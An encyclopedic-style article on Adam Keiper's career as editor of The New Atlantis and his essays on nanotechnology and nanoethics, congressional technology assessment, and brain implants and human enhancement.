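# Adam Keiper: editor of The New Atlantis and critic of technology

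## Keiper's career and The New Atlantis

Adam Keiper is an American editor and essayist. In 2003 he helped found The New Atlantis, a quarterly journal on the ethics and politics of science and technology, and he edited it from 2007 to 2017. His essays for the journal deal with space exploration, nanotechnology, science advice for Congress, brain implants and artificial intelligence. He is now executive editor of The Bulwark, a political news and opinion outlet. He has a B.A. in political science from American University, according to *Adam Keiper*, a profile by the Jewish educational organisation Tikvah.

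Before The New Atlantis launched, Keiper founded a think tank in Washington, D.C., the Center for the Study of Technology and Society (CSTS), and he was its president when the journal began. The center dates from 2000, according to *Center for the Study of Technology and Society (TECSOC)*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks nonprofits. The center says on its own site that its mission is to improve the nation's understanding of the moral and political questions that science raises, and that it also aims to promote American strength and "to defend American values".

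### The launch in 2003

The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative think tank in Washington, launched The New Atlantis on 20 May 2003. Eric Cohen, who directed EPPC's project on biotechnology and American democracy, was the editor, and Keiper was managing editor.

Both the journal and later biographers call Keiper a cofounder, but the launch publicity did not. Writers Write's *Think Tank Launches Technology and Politics Magazine* (2003) calls Cohen "editor and founder" and Keiper only managing editor. Keiper's biography at The New Atlantis calls him a "cofounder" without explaining why. The likeliest reason is the work he did, which at a new quarterly with a handful of staff was a good part of founding the magazine. On the masthead for Summer 2003, the second issue, Keiper's name comes right after Cohen's. Authors were to send their manuscripts to Keiper, and advertisers were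 to phone him.

The journal takes its name from Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1627), a fable about an island society with advanced science. Bacon was one of the great early champions of modern science, so his book seems an odd source for the name of a journal full of worries about it. The editors explained the choice in a note printed in each issue, including the Winter 2011 issue of The New Atlantis (2011). They credit Bacon with also foreseeing some of the social and moral difficulties, though they concede that the book "perhaps it seduces more than it warns." Ari Schulman, the journal's present editor, went further in an anniversary essay for The New Atlantis (2023), acknowledging that the usual critique of modern technology casts Bacon as a main antagonist and that this critique had strongly influenced the journal.

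Cohen set out the purpose of The New Atlantis in its first editorial, "The New Politics of Technology" (2003). He concluded from the recent attacks of 11 September 2001 that terrorists might one day use advanced weapons against American cities, and that only advanced technology (vaccines, missile defences, surveillance) could protect those cities. The journal was to help readers avoid "the extremes of euphoria and despair". Cohen argued that engineers can often fix a broken machine or a drug with side effects, but that engineering gives little help in deciding when to use a technology and when to hold back, which requires some idea of a good life and a good society. He was arguing for limits on technology, not against technology as such. He thought that human folly and evil often make new technology a moral duty, and he answered "a resounding, if sober, yes" to the question of whether modern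 life is worth preserving.

The editorial is most critical of bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology. Cohen called the field "largely adrift" and argued that bioethicists had narrowed their work to maximising personal choice and sharing out medical resources more equally, neglecting human dignity and the religious views of ordinary citizens. He thought the political parties offered little guidance either, because conservatives attacked the Food and Drug Administration for slowing medical research while asking for new limits on biotechnology, and liberals objected to the exploitation of nature but celebrated deep interventions in human biology.

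The journal was part of the political fight over cloning and embryonic stem cells during George W. Bush's administration. Its staff overlapped heavily with the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised Bush on these issues. Yuval Levin was a senior editor of the journal and a senior research analyst at the Council, and Cohen, according to his New Atlantis biography, was for a time a senior consultant to the Council. The first issue carried "Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls" by Leon Kass, whom the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *The New Atlantis Journal Launches* (2003) described as Bush's top bioethics adviser, and in 2005 the editors printed part of a Council report on ageing. A reader in 2003 would have been right to see The New Atlantis as the magazine of one camp, though an unusually learned one. William Safire, the *New York Times* columnist and an early admirer, wrote to praise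 Kass's essay but warned the editors not to let their "anti-Promethean mindset" confine them to a single point of view.

It is hard to tell how much the journal influenced those debates. Schulman credits its writers with a crucial role in proposing alternatives to research that destroys embryos. He says that this policy encouraged the discovery of induced pluripotent stem cells, which scientists make by reprogramming adult cells. But he was writing as the journal's editor on its anniversary, and he offers no evidence there that the policy contributed to the discovery.

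In his essay, Kass also took on transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. The journal's writers would return to the subject for years. Transhumanists regard those limits as problems to solve, while Kass and most of the journal's other writers thought some of them give human life its shape. The quarrel goes beyond medicine. In the same first issue, the political scientist Charles T. Rubin wrote about artificial intelligence as a project "to make human beings extinct."

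### Keiper as editor

Cohen gave up the editorship in February 2007. By the Summer 2007 issue, the masthead of The New Atlantis listed Keiper as editor and Cohen as editor-at-large.

Keiper had already done much of his own writing by then. The back-issue list of The New Atlantis has five essays by him from 2003 to early 2006. They include long pieces on nanotechnology, science advice for Congress and brain implants, and two on space, in which he described NASA's problems and made a moral case for exploration. He wrote less as editor, publishing an essay on the ethics of nanotechnology in 2007, an essay with Schulman on "Friendly" artificial intelligence in 2011, and a few shorter pieces. His biography at the journal also lists two editorials about science under Barack Obama, from the Winter 2009 and Winter/Spring 2013 issues.

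Keiper was also a fellow of EPPC. An undated author note from the Claremont Review of Books, *Adam Keiper*, lists him as both editor and fellow, and he used both titles before Congress in May 2016. The fellowship's start and end dates are undocumented.

The masthead of The New Atlantis (2010) for Fall 2009–Winter 2010 still listed EPPC as sole publisher. In 2010, EPPC formed a joint venture with CSTS, Keiper's old think tank, to publish the journal. For Fall 2010, the masthead of The New Atlantis (2011) listed CSTS alone as publisher, and one issue later it listed CSTS "in partnership with" EPPC. Keiper now edited a journal whose publisher he had founded, which may be why a biography at American Purpose, a magazine for which he is a contributing editor, calls him the "longtime editor and publisher" of The New Atlantis.

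CSTS's revenue grew from $75,334 in 2011 to $538,510 in 2016, according to the tax filings that InfluenceWatch lists. Nearly half of the 2016 revenue came from one grant of $252,920 from the John Templeton Foundation.

Keiper's decade as editor ran roughly from issue 16 (Spring 2007) to issue 52 (Spring 2017), and the journal covered a wider range of subjects than its origins would suggest. It continued to publish on bioethics and devoted two whole issues to reports from the Witherspoon Council on Ethics and the Integrity of Science, one on the stem cell debates (2012) and one on human cloning (2015). Schulman says readers still bring up pieces such as "Do Elephants Have Souls?" (2013), in which Caitrin Nicol, Keiper's managing editor, went through the evidence for intelligence and emotion in animals. In 2016 Keiper ran "Saving Science" by the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz, who argued that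 scientists must leave the laboratory and work on problems in the real world. Critical replies from scientists and policy experts filled the correspondence section the following year. Keiper also gave space to the other side on human enhancement. In the Summer 2011 issue, the science writer Ronald Bailey argued for using technology to improve people, and an opponent's response followed.

Congress invited Keiper to give his views once in this period, on 25 May 2016, when he testified to the Joint Economic Committee on robots and automation. The economist Harry Holzer also testified, as did a witness who had cowritten *The Second Machine Age*, a book about work and digital technology. In *Testimony Presented to the Joint Economic Committee*, Keiper (2016) reminded the members that one of their subcommittees had held two weeks of hearings on automation in October 1955. Keiper (2016) then posted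 the text on Futurisms, the journal's blog, and noted that part of it came from his essay with Schulman.

### The 2016 report and the question of peer review

The New Atlantis has never been a scientific journal. In *Our Purpose*, the editors describe it as "not an academic journal but a public journal of ideas." Editors and fact-checkers go over the articles and consult outside experts on technical subjects. This differs from peer review, in which a journal sends a manuscript to independent specialists who advise on whether to publish it. The difference hardly matters for most of what Keiper published, such as an essay on elephants' souls, because nobody expects essays of that kind to be peer reviewed.

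In the late summer of 2016, Keiper gave a whole issue of *The New Atlantis* to "Sexuality and Gender", a report by Lawrence Mayer and the psychiatrist Paul McHugh. The 143-page review of existing research has 373 notes, and its best-known conclusion was that scientific evidence does not support the idea that gay people are "born that way". In the journal's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the editors defended the lack of peer review by comparing themselves to *The New Yorker* and *The Atlantic*, which also publish on science without it. They added that the report summarised studies that had already passed peer review.

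The psychologist Warren Throckmorton was unconvinced. *The Editor of The New Atlantis Responds to My Critique* prints Keiper's reply to his criticisms with Throckmorton's own responses. Throckmorton thought Mayer and McHugh should have discussed epigenetics (chemical marks that affect how genes work) and a major review of the same field that had appeared online that April. Keiper answered that the research on epigenetics was inconclusive and that the April review had come too late. Throckmorton's deeper complaint was that Mayer and McHugh professed uncertainty about what causes sexual orientation, yet spoke firmly against one popular account of it. Keiper saw no contradiction, arguing that a lack of good rival theories is not evidence for a theory.

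Keiper is right on that narrow point of logic. His response was weaker on a study of childhood sexual abuse that Mayer and McHugh had used. Throckmorton had found contradictory figures in one of the study's tables. Keiper promised to raise the error with Mayer and McHugh, but thought it made no difference because they drew no conclusions about causes. Throckmorton then quoted a passage in which they wrote that abuse "may sometimes be a causal contributor" to a non-heterosexual orientation, though they called the idea speculative. Throckmorton also had to correct his own post, which had accused Mayer and McHugh of missing a genetic study that they had discussed.

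The comparison with *The New Yorker* seems weak for a literature review, whose quality depends on which studies the authors include and how they weigh them. Independent reviewers would have questioned those choices before publication. Keiper, who said plainly that he was neither a scientist nor a physician, had worked carefully on the report with its authors for months, so he could not also serve as an independent check.

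### Handover, independence and The Bulwark

Keiper left the editorship a year later. The New Atlantis' *A Note to Our Readers* (2017), dated 5 September, announced that Schulman would succeed him. Schulman had risen under Keiper from assistant editor in 2010 to senior editor and then executive editor, and had written for the journal on the philosophy of mind, satellite navigation and the Ebola outbreak. In his farewell, Keiper thanked the journal's writers, readers and backers, and said that his colleagues' intelligence and dedication had made the work "fun, a joy, and an honor". He called Schulman "a writer and editor of immense gifts". Keiper stayed on the masthead as a senior editor.

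The journal's break with EPPC followed within four months, when CSTS became the sole owner and publisher on 1 January 2018. The two organisations announced the change in the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *The New Atlantis Becomes Independent* (2018). Ed Whelan, EPPC's president, said that the joint venture "had accomplished its purpose", and the announcement shows no sign of a quarrel. CSTS had taken in $184,152 in 2017 against expenses of $485,121, and it had about $71,000 in assets when the journal became independent. The gap may overstate the shortfall, because nonprofits often book a grant for several years all at once, and in 2018 revenue was back above expenses. Keiper also kept a formal tie to the journal through CSTS. InfluenceWatch lists him on its board in a profile that draws on sources from late 2022.

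In 2017, Keiper moved to *The Weekly Standard*, a conservative magazine, as books and arts editor. William Kristol, the magazine's editor in 2003, had praised *The New Atlantis* when it launched that year. Adweek reported that Keiper replaced Philip Terzian, who moved to full-time writing. *The Weekly Standard* closed in December 2018.

In the same year, The Bulwark began as a refuge for Republicans disillusioned by Donald Trump's takeover of their party, according to Deseret News (2025). It is unclear when Keiper joined, but he was executive editor by late 2022. He still held the post in 2026, according to The Webby Awards' *The Triad* (2026). That year The Triad, a Bulwark newsletter edited by Jonathan V. Last, won a People's Voice prize for internet publishing.

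## Nanotechnology, its ethics, and science advice for Congress

In 2000 Congress approved the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal programme to coordinate research on structures a few billionths of a metre across, with a first budget of $422 million. Keiper, then managing editor, argued in a long essay, *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (2003), that few of the people paying for the research understood what it was. He attributed much of the confusion to scientists who used "nanotechnology" to mean two very different things.

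Most of what companies called nanotechnology was materials science. Some substances gain useful new properties as very fine particles, and by 2003 manufacturers were adding such particles to sunscreens, paints and stain-resistant clothes. But the word also covered molecular manufacturing, Eric Drexler's proposal to build objects atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. Keiper compared their uses in the cosmetics industry, where ordinary nanotechnology could improve your eyeshadow and Drexler's could give you "a whole new face".

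### Drexler, Smalley and the assembler

Drexler's plan depends on the assembler, a machine he described in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. It would bond atoms in whatever arrangement its instructions specified. One assembler would take far too long to make anything large enough to see, so assemblers would first have to make copies of themselves. If each machine builds one copy per round, a single assembler becomes about a billion after thirty rounds. Drexler imagined pumping assemblers into a vat with fuel, raw materials and a "seed" holding the plans, and taking out a finished rocket engine in less than a day.

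The best-known critic of this idea was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University with a Nobel Prize for discovering a new class of carbon molecules. Smalley told a congressional subcommittee in 1999 that Drexler's nanotechnology would "always remain a fantasy", and in 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that it would need "magic fingers". An atom bonds with whatever is near it, so a machine placing one atom has to control the neighbouring atoms too. That takes several manipulators, which are also made of atoms and so would not fit in the space. The atom would also tend to stick to the manipulator.

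Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers of this kind. Living cells already build precise structures, using enzymes (proteins that drive particular chemical reactions) and ribosomes (which make proteins). He wrote that if such structures were impossible, life would be too. Keiper called this answer "devastating".

The ribosome refutes the claim that no molecular machine can build anything precisely. But a ribosome only links about twenty kinds of amino acid into chains, while Drexler wanted an assembler that could make "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". The fact that some molecular machines work is weak evidence that a general-purpose one would.

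Smalley moved to roughly this position in December 2003, a few months after Keiper's essay, when he and Drexler debated in *Chemical & Engineering News*. According to Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, he now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said enzymes need water, which rules out most materials beyond the "meat and bone of biology". Drexler cofounded Foresight, so it is hardly neutral, but its reply on this point is good. Chemists had known since 1984 that many enzymes also work in organic solvents, and a few work on vapours with no liquid at all. For the harder task of building with diamond, Foresight relied on calculations. One modelled a procedure that nobody had carried out in a laboratory, in which a tool carries a carbon atom to a diamond surface, bonds it there, twists to break one of the bonds holding the atom to the tool,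 and pulls away.

Keiper put too much weight on the lack of a refutation. He wrote that no scientist had made a "rock-solid argument" against molecular manufacturing, and suggested that some mainstream critics didn't know what they were talking about. By the logic he later used against Throckmorton, the lack of good objections was not evidence that an assembler would work. He conceded in the essay that nobody knew how to make one.

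### Gray goo, a ban and a grand challenge

In 1986 Drexler warned of "gray goo", self-copying assemblers that run out of control and devour all life on Earth. By 1990 he thought an accident unlikely, because an assembler designed to run on special fluid in a vat could not survive outdoors, just as a car could not refuel from tree sap. Keiper answered that a terrorist or an enemy state might deliberately build the kind of dangerous assembler that a sensible engineer would avoid.

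He took his figures from Robert Freitas, a researcher on medical nanomachines, who had calculated how fast such an attack could go. In theory the machines could consume the biosphere in under three hours. The authorities would notice the heat at once, but would probably have too little time to respond. Machines slow enough to cause almost no warming would need twenty months, which would leave time to organise a defence. Keiper also thought narrower weapons were possible, including ones that killed only particular groups of people.

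The technologist Bill Joy concluded in 2000 that the world should give up this research, under international treaties with inspections. Keiper thought a ban would fail because nanotechnology doesn't need big laboratories or budgets, and scientists could easily pass off a secret project as ordinary chemistry or physics. In his view, a ban could work only with policing on a totalitarian scale, as Drexler had warned, or after a disaster frightened everyone into obeying it.

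Congress was considering "grand challenges" for nanotechnology, modeled on the Moon landing, and Keiper then made the surprising suggestion that the first assembler would be an excellent one, with a nanoscale computer or robotic arm as a step along the way. The initiative's founders had chosen less ambitious goals, such as fitting the Library of Congress into a device the size of a sugar cube, as they recall in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, published in Issues in Science and Technology.

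Keiper never explained why the government should hurry to develop a machine he had just described as a possible weapon of mass destruction. His best argument would have been that if a ban won't work, somebody will eventually build an assembler, and an open programme in a democracy is safer than a secret one elsewhere. That argument works only if the assembler is feasible. If it is, a public programme might also bring the danger forward by years.

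Congress nearly ordered a study of whether "molecular manufacturing" was feasible, but the provision was removed from a nanotechnology bill late in the legislative process, according to an unsigned article in the Winter 2004 issue of *The New Atlantis*. The final version called for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible, which chemists had already shown. An official of the industry's lobby group had admitted to a reporter that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to get the original study removed. In *Assessing the Nanotech Revolution* (2005), the journal's editors asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, for a clear verdict on molecular manufacturing. In its report in late 2006, the Council called for experiments to find out what molecular manufacturing could do.

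In 2003, Keiper cited one expert who expected molecular manufacturing in 20 or 30 years. The early end of that forecast has passed, and no one has publicly demonstrated a working assembler.

### The case against nanoethics

By 2007 Keiper had become much more skeptical of futuristic claims about nanotechnology. In 2003 he had asked whether people would "choose a future as men or machines". In *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* (2007) he complained about academics who slipped from current science to "the most far-out imaginings of futurists". He now called gray goo "passé" and said Drexler's machines "might not ever" exist. He did not say what had changed his mind, but four years had passed without an assembler, and the federal government had spent nothing on developing one. His 2007 criticism also applies to some of his own speculation in 2003, about nanomachines that would let people pick their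 age.

Keiper's actual target was nanoethics, a new academic field with its own journal and many conferences. He compared it unfavourably with bioethics. When bioethics began in earnest in the 1960s, doctors had been practising medicine for thousands of years, and ethicists could apply old methods to old problems. Nanoethicists were mostly studying the possible effects of machines that nobody had built.

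Keiper saw three problems with nanoethics. The first was that nanoethicists didn't agree on the facts. The second was that they made political proposals, such as "arms control" for weapons that did not exist, with no idea who would carry them out. The third was that they adopted whatever values were current, such as sustainable development, and rarely asked which human goods were worth defending. Fritz Allhoff, a philosopher working on the same questions, also had doubts, and argued in *On the Autonomy and Justification of Nanoethics* (2007) that nanoethics could be only as coherent as nanotechnology itself.

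Keiper's most interesting argument is about facts. A technology that people can imagine may not be possible, and a possible one may never be developed. If it is developed, it may not turn out as people expected, and either way it will have consequences that nobody intended.

Some invented numbers show how quickly the uncertainty builds up. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the technology is possible, a 50% chance that it arrives if it is possible, and a 50% chance that it arrives roughly as expected if it arrives at all. The forecast then has a 12.5% chance of being right. Adding a 50% chance that side effects don't upset the forecast lowers this to about 6%. Keiper would put that last 50% lower, since he thought unintended consequences were certain. An ethicist who writes as if the forecast were settled is ignoring a 94% chance that it is wrong.

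But the technology still has a 25% chance of arriving in some form under those same numbers, and in most of those cases the forecast is wrong anyway. The chain is therefore a strong argument against planning for one detailed future, but a much weaker one against preparing for the technology at all.

Patrick Lin, who directed a small organisation called the Nanoethics Group, made a similar point in the Summer 2007 letters to The New Atlantis. He wrote that governments plan for terrorist attacks even though they don't know how terrorists will attack. A small chance of a very large harm can justify a lot of preparation. As an invented example, suppose a disaster has a 6% chance of happening and would cost 1,000 times as much as preparing for it. The expected loss is then 60 times the cost of preparing, so the preparation pays for itself if it cuts the risk by a sixtieth.

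The weakness in this reply is its assumption that preparation would reduce the risk. People who plan against terrorism know what bombs do, but nobody in 2007 knew what an assembler could do, so a plan to control one might have had no effect or a bad one. Keiper made this argument against another correspondent, Rosalyn Berne of the University of Virginia, who thought that premature ethics would at worst change nothing. He answered that it could produce reckless policies that blocked useful technologies or encouraged harmful ones.

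Lin also argued that it is better to be too early than too late, citing genetically modified food, cloning and internet privacy. The British scholar David Collingridge had described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built their lives and businesses around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

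Keiper's case rests on how little anyone can know early on about a new technology's effects. He asked whether the world would be better off if universities had employed automobile ethicists in 1900, perhaps with a journal called *CarEthics*. Those ethicists would probably have worried about frightened horses and failed to foresee the suburbs. But cars also support Lin's argument about the expense of waiting, because by the time anyone understood what they did to cities, it was very expensive to do much about it.

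Lin proposed that ethics develop alongside the technology, with constant revision as the facts came in. Keiper made fun of this too, picturing an exhausted man running after a locomotive. He then concluded that ethicists should apply old principles "to the reality of nanotechnology as it develops", which is close to Lin's proposal. They mainly disagreed about how far ahead to look and whether the work needed its own discipline.

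The historians Cyrus Mody, Patrick McCray and Jody Roberts thought Keiper had the timing backwards. In their letter, which appears in full as *Need for Nanoethics??* (2007), they pointed out that transistors were shrinking to the nanoscale, which made a fifty-year-old industry part of nanotechnology. That industry was responsible for 29 federal Superfund toxic clean-up sites in one Californian county, and no group of professional ethicists had ever studied it. Keiper replied that pollution had been a major policy concern for years without ethicists' involvement. He was right, but nanoethics is harder to call premature if nanotechnology includes the microchip.

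Everyone in the exchange could agree on studying the safety of nanoparticles, which were already on sale. Keiper noted that the Environmental Protection Agency had decided it could regulate a Samsung washing machine as a pesticide because Samsung advertised that its silver ions killed germs. Samsung could avoid the rule by changing the advertisement without changing the machine. Keiper wanted better-organised research on toxicity, and thought that rules much stricter than mandatory disclosure would mean "regulating from ignorance". Such research is also a sensible response to Collingridge's dilemma, because it reduces ignorance about a technology while the technology is still easy to change.

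### An office to advise Congress

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which opened in 1974, once gave Congress its own experts on questions like these. In *Science and Congress*, from the Fall 2004/Winter 2005 issue, Keiper told the office's history and argued for a successor.

At its height OTA published between twenty and thirty reports a year, on subjects from missile basing to hip fractures. Committee chairmen requested most of them, and a board with six members from each party had to approve each study. The staff set out options and left recommendations to politicians. In 1983, for instance, a committee asked OTA about lie detectors. The staff reviewed the research and found no scientific support for using polygraphs to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress strictly limited the practice.

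After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, they cut OTA's funding to zero. This saved only about $20 million a year, but they could say they had abolished a whole agency. They also complained that its reports took too long, often 18 to 24 months. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, said that members could talk to scientists directly. Keiper thought this naive, because a congressman who hears from two scientists who disagree can't tell which is right.

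Keiper believed the deeper reason was distrust, which he took seriously, and he listed the Republicans' grievances. Senator Edward Kennedy, a leading liberal, had chaired OTA's board in the 1970s, and colleagues in both parties accused him of using the agency for his own ends. The second director was a liberal Republican who later became a Democrat, and the third went on to work for Bill Clinton. Former employees told Keiper that the staff were "80 to 90 percent Democratic". The Republicans' greatest grievance was over three reports in the 1980s on Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield. In the earliest, a physicist on contract put the chance of success so low that the plan "should not serve as the basis of public expectation or national policy".

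A Democratic staff can still write a fair report, and Keiper mostly admired OTA's work. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, defends the missile reports in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*. He says that the dispute was technical and that the missile shield, as first planned, would not have worked. He doubts that the reports were the main reason OTA closed, and instead blames its dependence on committee chairmen, which left it with few supporters when a third of the members changed at once. Keiper had noticed this weakness too, and he pointed out that the first missile paper had not gone through OTA's usual outside review, which made it easier for Republicans to dismiss.

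Keiper argued to conservatives that a successor to the OTA would save money by warning Congress off wasteful projects. He credited one OTA report on the Social Security Administration's computers with helping to save several hundred million dollars, enough to run the OTA for over a decade. He also argued that a new office would protect the separation of powers, because a Congress without its own experts has to take the president's word on technical questions. It would also bring some oversight to a scientific establishment he considered "astonishingly ungoverned". He thought it reasonable to fear another left-leaning bureaucracy but "defeatist" to assume the worst without trying. He thought such an office could examine the National Nanotechnology Initiative, among other subjects.

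From 2011, Republicans held part of Congress under a Democratic president, which is when the argument about presidential power should have appealed to them most. But they cut Congress's own budget again, as Rob Wolfe recounts in the Washington Monthly.

Congress acted only after an embarrassment in 2018, when members questioned technology executives on television and one senator asked how Facebook made money if its users didn't pay. It then encouraged its auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to set up a new science office, according to GAO testimony. The Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team began work in January 2019. Some Democrats wanted to revive OTA, but at a hearing that year a Florida Republican was still complaining about the missile reports.

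The new office has some of the features Keiper listed in 2005, when he wanted a successor that would work faster, write shorter pieces as well as long studies, and drop the old name. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), the team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers by March 2025, and it gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024. It produces about five full assessments a year, far fewer than OTA produced, though it also audits federal programmes. The team had 94 staff when GAO described it in *The Return of Science and Technology Assessment for Congress*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Wolfe counted 150 about four years after the launch, roughly as many as OTA had.

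The team's influence is harder to judge. In 2021 it found that a planned system for detecting biological attacks could produce more false alarms, and the Department of Homeland Security withdrew the system, at least for a time. But the team's advice on the 2022 law to subsidise American chip factories came late in the drafting, and its director told Wolfe that the advice probably had limited effect.

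Keiper had doubted that GAO's auditors were suited to technology assessment. He found that the two assessments GAO tried in 2002 and 2004 had thorough research but thin policy analysis, and he quoted an OTA veteran's remark that "GAO looks back, carefully." Blair makes a similar complaint about the present team, which he says lacks the peer review and outside expertise that made OTA's work strong. Wolfe also found that the team doesn't use outsiders as coauthors and has no apparent plans for true peer review.

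There is little sign that Keiper's essay helped create the office, but people who study Congress still read it. LegBranch's *What Did the Office of Technology Assessment Do and Why Was It Defunded?* recommended it in 2016, and Blair's interviewer quoted Keiper's story about a congressman who asked for OTA's one-page summaries to be double-spaced. Blair remembered the request and said that members had also asked for larger type.

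## Brain implants and the transhumanist future

In *The Age of Neuroelectronics* (2006), Keiper wanted to work out which brain-machine interfaces were worth worrying about. These devices read signals from the nervous system or send signals into it. Tens of thousands of people already had brain implants at the time, whereas nobody had built an assembler when he wrote about nanotechnology in 2003.

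Keiper split the future into three periods. In the near term, implants would be crude and brain surgery risky, so only people with no better option would want them, and he was glad for those people to have them. Transhumanists hoped that in the far future they could copy minds into computers, which they call uploading. Keiper thought it "a fool's errand" to guess whether that could ever work. He placed the "greatest questions" in between, when surgery would be safe enough and implants good enough for healthy people to want them too.

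### What implants could do then, and what they can do now

The oldest way to get signals out of a human brain is electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the skull. Keiper compared it to standing outside a neighbour's house during a dinner party, with the windows shut, the stereo loud and the guests speaking a language you don't know. You can probably tell whether they are friendly or angry, and you might guess that they are talking about sports, but you can't follow the conversation.

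In the late 1980s two researchers used brain waves to let volunteers spell. They flashed rows and columns of letters and watched for a brain wave that appeared when the right letter lit up. The volunteers managed 2.3 characters a minute, so a sentence of fifty characters would take more than twenty minutes.

An electrode inside the brain picks up signals from a few neurons much more clearly than one outside it. In 1998 Johnny Ray, a former drywall contractor left almost completely paralysed by a stroke, learned to move a cursor by imagining moving his hand. When Keiper wrote, two patients had a newer 96-electrode implant called BrainGate. He thought such devices made sense "for almost no one", because they were expensive, tiring to use and inaccurate, and most implants stopped working well after a few months.

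Devices that send signals into the nervous system were much further along. More than 80,000 patients had used cochlear implants, which restore some hearing by stimulating nerves in the ear. More than 30,000 had received deep brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. Keiper wrote that the treatment works but that nobody knows how.

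He was right to be cautious about the devices that read signals. Fifteen years later, only 34 people in the world had an implanted brain-computer interface, according to a manufacturer quoted in Salvo's *Chipped Hands, Chipped Heads*. Scientific American's *Are Cyborg Warriors a Good Idea?* notes that electrodes were still failing after a few months or years.

The few patients with brain implants could do more and more, though. Keiper had described a monkey in Andrew Schwartz's laboratory in Pittsburgh that fed itself with a robotic arm. In 2012 Jan Scheuermann, a paralysed patient of Schwartz's, used her thoughts to steer a robotic arm and eat a chocolate bar. Keiper had also described a Peruvian factory owner, unable even to blink, who spelled his name with an EEG device in 2002. Scientists first documented a completely paralysed person forming whole sentences twenty years later, according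 to *The Man Who Controls Computers With His Mind*, a *New York Times* article.

In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. He learned to control a computer mouse and play online chess, according to an article on the Lifeboat Foundation's site. His case got enormous attention, though Ray had moved a cursor by thought 26 years earlier.

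The results from 2025 are more surprising. Live Forever Club's *Brain Interface*, a collection of news reports, includes an August story about an implant that decodes inner speech, the words a patient thinks but doesn't say. This goes well beyond Keiper's dinner party analogy, because the device is inside the head and can make out words, although putting it there still takes surgery.

A September story describes AI that helped people, one of them paralysed, to control robotic arms faster. Keiper had expected something like this because he doubted that any interface developed from those of 2006 could direct all 29 independent movements of a human arm and hand. He thought computers in the artificial limb would have to do part of the work, so that the user would decide to grasp a cup and the hand would adjust its own grip.

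His near-term forecast has held up well, but it was easy to get right because he set no dates and "crude, but useful to the severely disabled" covers a lot of possible progress.

### When a treatment becomes an upgrade

The middle period depends on the difference between therapy and enhancement. Therapy brings an impaired ability back towards normal, and enhancement takes someone beyond normal. A cochlear implant for a deaf person is therapy, while an implant that gave a person with ordinary hearing a bat's hearing range would be enhancement.

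Keiper's best evidence that the line between therapy and enhancement might not hold comes from deep brain stimulation. The electrode has four contacts, and doctors can choose which to switch on. A Harvard neurosurgeon told the President's Council on Bioethics about a patient in Belgium who preferred contact two for ordinary days at home and contact four for parties, because it made her livelier and more articulate. The surgeon had a patient of his own, a graphic designer with severe Tourette's syndrome, whose employer noticed better colour and layout in her work when one of the contacts was on.

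Keiper thought nobody would have brain surgery just to become more creative any time soon, and that because the implants were so poorly understood, an attempt could just as easily make someone duller. But both of these women had surgery because they were ill, and the improvement came from the implants. Enhancement could therefore begin among patients, long before surgery is safe enough for anyone else and earlier than Keiper's three periods suggest.

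He also saw how business might speed the spread of brain stimulation. In July 2005 American regulators approved a device that stimulates a nerve in the neck, as a last resort for severe depression. Its maker had reportedly hired hundreds of salespeople to reach four million patients whom other treatments had failed. Keiper wondered how long the device would remain a last resort, and whether brain stimulation would end up like cosmetic surgery.

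The commercial pressure did come, mostly from investors in devices that read the brain. Companies in the field raised more than $300 million in about a year, according to Stanford University's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse*, from around 2021. Medical researchers wanted to help patients in desperate need, while Musk wanted implants for any consumer who wanted one, and Neuralink had designed a surgical chair for a routine 30-minute procedure. But the people with implants in the 2025 reports were still patients, not healthy consumers.

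### The case for going ahead

In the essay, Keiper quoted the transhumanist Ramez Naam at length. Naam's book *More Than Human* imagined implants that would carry a loved one's emotions into your brain, so that you would feel what your spouse or child was feeling instead of guessing. You could turn the sense up or down. Couples could share everything they saw and felt, and people could record experiences and replay them for a friend or for thousands of strangers.

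Keiper called these "shallow, solipsistic aspirations". Solipsism is the belief that only your own mind exists, or more loosely complete self-absorption, so it's an odd charge to make against someone who wants to know how his wife feels. Keiper's complaint about parents snooping on their children's feelings is much better, because a child has good reasons to keep some feelings private, and a dial that only the parent controls would take that choice away. Naam's idea looks less fanciful than it did. Live Forever Club's collection includes an October 2025 entry about a paralysed man who moved another person's hand through his brain implant, with some sensation shared between the two.

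Ronald Bailey made the fuller case in *The Case for Enhancing People* (2011), which Keiper published. Bailey expected enhancements to help people flourish and make them more virtuous, and he thought liberal institutions could keep the peace between enhanced and unenhanced people. He argued that it makes no moral difference whether schooling, a pill or a gene raises someone's intelligence. To critics who feared that much longer lives would weaken character, he answered that average life expectancy in America had already risen from 48 to 78 in a century, and that nobody wanted to reverse that gain for the sake of virtue.

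That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the present human lifespan is exactly right. It is less useful for implants, because living longer doesn't involve a company's device adjusting your mood. Bailey's borrowed definition of enhancement is also a problem, because it counts only interventions that increase people's capacity to flourish. That makes enhancements good for flourishing by definition, and the hard question becomes which implants count as enhancements.

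Bailey argues for political toleration. Because citizens disagree about the meaning of life, he says, a free society shouldn't let a majority impose its answer, and people who dislike enhancement can decline it, as the Amish decline much modern technology. In *Liberation Biology, Lost in the Cosmos*, a reply in the same issue, Benjamin Storey concedes that no sober person can dismiss Bailey's appeals to liberty, progress and virtue.

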